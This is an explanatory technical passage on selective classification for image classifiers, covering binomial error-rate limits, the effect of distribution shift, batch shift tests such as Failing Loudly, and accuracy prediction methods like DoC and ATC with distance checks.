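Calculating a false alarm rate requires only familiar inputs, but calculating an error rate requires correct labels. Suppose a laboratory fixes a threshold, applies it to new labelled images, and finds 2 errors among 200 accepted answers. The observed error rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use the exact binomial limit. For k errors in m accepted answers, the upper limit b is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors equals δ:

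Σ (m choose j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j = 0, ..., k.

If the true error rate were 3.1 per cent, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 errors in 200 answers would be about 0.2, 1.2 and 3.7 per cent, a total of about 5 per cent. The laboratory can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is at most about 3.1 per cent. With 20 errors in 2,000 answers, the observed rate would still be 1 per cent, but the limit would fall to about 1.45 per cent. Even with no errors in 200 answers, the limit would be 1.5 per cent.

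Statisticians call this the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit, after a 1934 paper. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends the limit for setting conservative thresholds.

The limit of 3.1 per cent is too low if the laboratory tried several thresholds on the same images and kept the best. Geifman and El-Yaniv search for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, and they divide δ by the number of steps. For 250 labelled images, the search takes eight steps, so each limit uses δ = 0.05/8. If the search ends with 2 errors in 200 accepted answers, the limit is 4.4 per cent.

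They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with softmax confidence as the score, using about 5,000 labelled images to choose the threshold and a δ of 0.001. For a target error rate of 2 per cent, the system accepted 85 per cent of separate test images and misclassified 1.5 per cent of those. The test error rate stayed within the limit for all six targets they tried. The method also works with a distance score, because the guarantee does not depend on how well the score ranks errors. But with a poor score, the system may have to reject many more answers, or the best limit it can find may be far from the target.

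### What a shift does to the guarantees

The guarantees assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the held-out inputs. After a shift, the false alarm guarantee still applies to inputs from the original distribution. But if the laboratory has replaced its scanner, it may no longer produce any such inputs, and the detector might flag nearly every image.

The error rate can exceed the limit without any visible sign. Suppose 90 per cent of accepted images are clear, with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, and 10 per cent are difficult, with an error rate of 5.5 per cent. The overall error rate is 1 per cent. If difficult images rise to 60 per cent of those accepted, the overall rate becomes 3.5 per cent, above the laboratory's limit of 3.1 per cent, even though the classifier has not changed and is as accurate as before on each kind of image.

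If the laboratory knew the new proportions, it could correct for this by giving more weight to the difficult images in its labelled sample. In general, the correct weights are the density ratios described earlier, and *ConfHit* (2026) cites extensions of conformal p-values that handle covariate shift. But the ratios are hard to estimate, and if the labelled sample contains no images of some new kind, no weighting can reveal the classifier's error rate on them. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), on safety checks for power grids, avoids the problem by calibrating on a fresh sample from the new conditions.

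*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures how much coverage such repairs lose. When out-of-scope inputs rose to 30 per cent of the total, the precision of an outdated threshold fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored it to 0.935, but the system then accepted only 45.5 per cent of inputs. Reweighting failed completely when the inputs stayed the same but the chance of a correct outcome changed, because the density ratios then contain no information about the change. A distance score would miss it for the same reason. Fresh labels helped with a mild shift of this kind, though about half the coverage was lost. Under a stronger shift, the recalibrated system abstained on every input.

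A small shift weakens a conformal guarantee only slightly. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that its guarantee weakens by at most ρ if this distance is at most ρ. By the same reasoning, a detector with a guaranteed false alarm rate of 5 per cent flags at most 15 per cent of inputs from a distribution at distance 0.1. But if a drift classifier can separate the old scanner's images from the new one's without error, the distance is 1 and the guarantee no longer limits how many of the new images are flagged, even if the monitored classifier is as accurate as before.

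### Testing whether a batch has changed

With a batch of new images, engineers can compare whole distributions, which can reveal shifts too small to show in a single image. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) reduced each image to a few numbers and used statistical tests to compare images from before and after simulated shifts.

The best method tested uses the monitored classifier's softmax outputs. For each class, it compares the old and new distributions of that class's probability by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative curves. If 30 per cent of old images and 50 per cent of new ones have a "cat" probability below 0.1, the gap at that point is 20 percentage points. With ten classes there are ten tests, so the method reports a shift only if at least one test has a p-value below 0.005, which keeps the false alarm rate below 5 per cent.

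The table gives the share of shifts detected in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The shifts included noise, rotations, adversarial changes and missing examples of one class.

| Images in the new batch | Classifier's softmax outputs | Drift classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The drift classifier did badly with small batches because it has to learn the difference from half of the images and is then tested on the other half. Shifts that affected a small share of the images were also hard to detect. With 100 images, the softmax method detected 64 per cent of shifts when every image had changed but only 25 per cent when a tenth had. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that detectors for single inputs may be better when few images have changed.

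A detected shift can be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of a full rotation and tested it on photographs from the other half. Their shift tests detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers usually treat as samples from one distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ but did not matter for accuracy.

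To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues label the images that the drift classifier most confidently identifies as new and check the monitored classifier's answers against those labels. They report that this takes 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there are images in the batch, which would be 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images. But these images may be harder to classify than the rest, so the monitored classifier's error rate on them can overstate the harm. A random sample avoids this bias. If the monitored classifier is right on 80 of 100 randomly chosen images, its accuracy on the batch is about 80 per cent, give or take 8 points.

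### Predicting accuracy from distance or confidence

Without labels, accuracy on a new batch has to be estimated from the inputs and the classifier's output. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues compared several ways to do this for 12 ImageNet networks in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021). Some used the distance between the familiar and new sets of embeddings. The Fréchet distance, for example, compares their averages and spreads. In one dimension, if the averages are 0 and 3 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, the squared distance is 3² + (2 − 1)² = 10. Others used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares averages after a kernel mapping, or the performance of a drift classifier.

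Guillory and colleagues fitted a straight line to convert the distance between two sets into a predicted loss of accuracy. They fitted it to artificially altered images with known labels, then applied it to natural shifts such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames.

A simpler measure is the difference of confidences (DoC), which is the fall in average softmax confidence between familiar and new images. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 80 per cent and an average confidence of 85 per cent on familiar images, and its average confidence on a new batch is 70 per cent. The simplest version of DoC subtracts the 15-point fall in confidence from the familiar accuracy and predicts an accuracy of 65 per cent. Using the average confidence directly would give 70 per cent, because this ignores the classifier's existing overconfidence. The main version of DoC also fits a line, as the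 distance methods do.

On natural shifts, assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence reduced this to 9.2 points, and using DoC reduced it to 5.0. None of the distances did better than average confidence. MMD came closest, at 10 points, and the drift-classifier measures were not significantly better than assuming no change.

The distances did much better on new kinds of artificial alteration, where the Fréchet distance and DoC both had an average error of 3.9 points. The distances were therefore informative, but the line fitted to artificial shifts was wrong for natural ones. DoC had an average error of 38.9 points on ImageNet-A, the set of unusually hard photographs, and did worse than average confidence on two kinds of blur.

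### Adding a distance check

*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) used distance to correct an accuracy estimate based on confidence. The estimate came from average thresholded confidence (ATC), which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar validation images below it equals the classifier's error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 10 per cent of these images, 10 per cent fall below the threshold. The predicted accuracy on a new batch is the share of its images above the threshold.

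They add a distance check, counting an answer as right only if its image is also close enough to the training data. They measure the average distance from the image's embedding to its 25 nearest training embeddings and set the limit at the 99th percentile of this distance for validation images. If 780 of 1,000 new images pass the confidence threshold but 120 of these are too far away, the predicted accuracy falls from 78 to 66 per cent.

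In the class-wise version, each class has its own distance limit, because embeddings cluster more tightly in some classes than in others. The limit for neutrophils, for example, is the 99th percentile of the distances for validation images labelled as neutrophils, and it applies to every new image that the classifier assigns to that class. The overall limit applies to classes with fewer than 20 validation images.

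Roschewitz and Glocker ran tests on 13 tasks, with 18 to 259 models for each. The table shows the average error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the tests. COT, the strongest competing method, compares the classifier's probabilities on the new batch with the class proportions in the familiar data.

| Shift | ATC | ATC with one distance limit | ATC with class-wise limits | COT |
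|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs to sketches | 6.1 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 26.8 | 23.2 | 18.0 | 31.7 |
| Camelyon17, new hospitals | 6.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 7.2 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| Handwritten digits to house numbers | 49.5 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| Photographs to paintings, sketches and cartoons | 46.0 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

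The class-wise check reduced the error of the accuracy estimate by a median of 30 per cent compared with ATC and 27 per cent compared with COT. It was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, on 10 of the 13 tasks. When ATC also had a separate confidence threshold for each class, the median reduction was only 13 per cent. A similar distance check improved a proxy-model estimate, in which two networks trained with different random seeds label the same batch and the share of labels they agree on is the predicted accuracy. The check reduced the error of this estimate by a median of 13 per cent.

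The check can only lower an estimate. This usually helps because confidence-based estimates tend to be too high under natural shifts, but it can worsen an estimate that is already too low. Roschewitz and Glocker warn that the check may reject too many images under very large shifts, such as from photographs to drawings. For the wildlife cameras, they attribute the problem to the validation set, which lacked some of the species and so gave poor distance limits.

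### Why distance failed in one study and helped in the other

Guillory and colleagues reduced each batch to one distance and needed a fixed relation between that distance and the loss of accuracy. No such relation holds across all shifts, because the loss depends on the direction of a shift as well as its size. Suppose blurring the images produces a Fréchet distance of 10 and lowers accuracy by 20 points. The same relation would predict a 20-point loss for a new scanner that also produces a distance of 10 but lowers accuracy by only 2 points.

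Roschewitz and Glocker did not fit such a line. They measured distance for each image, used it only to exclude extreme cases, and used confidence for the rest of the estimate. Distance can therefore be a useful addition to confidence even when it is a poor replacement for it. Elder and colleagues similarly used drift classifiers to help set the interval around an accuracy that another model had predicted.

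The two studies also used different baselines. Guillory and colleagues showed that DoC was better than the distances, but in Roschewitz and Glocker's tests DoC did worse than plain ATC on every task. On sketches, its error was 19.3 points, compared with 6.1 for ATC. Roschewitz and Glocker's version of DoC may have been at a disadvantage, since they assumed no labelled shifted data were available for fitting a line.

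A distance check can improve the estimate of a batch's accuracy without identifying which answers are wrong. In the example with a predicted accuracy of 66 per cent, suppose that half of the 120 answers that the distance check excluded were right, and that 60 of the 660 counted answers were wrong. If all the low-confidence answers were also wrong, the true accuracy would be exactly 66 per cent, because the 60 right answers that were excluded would offset the 60 wrong answers that were counted.
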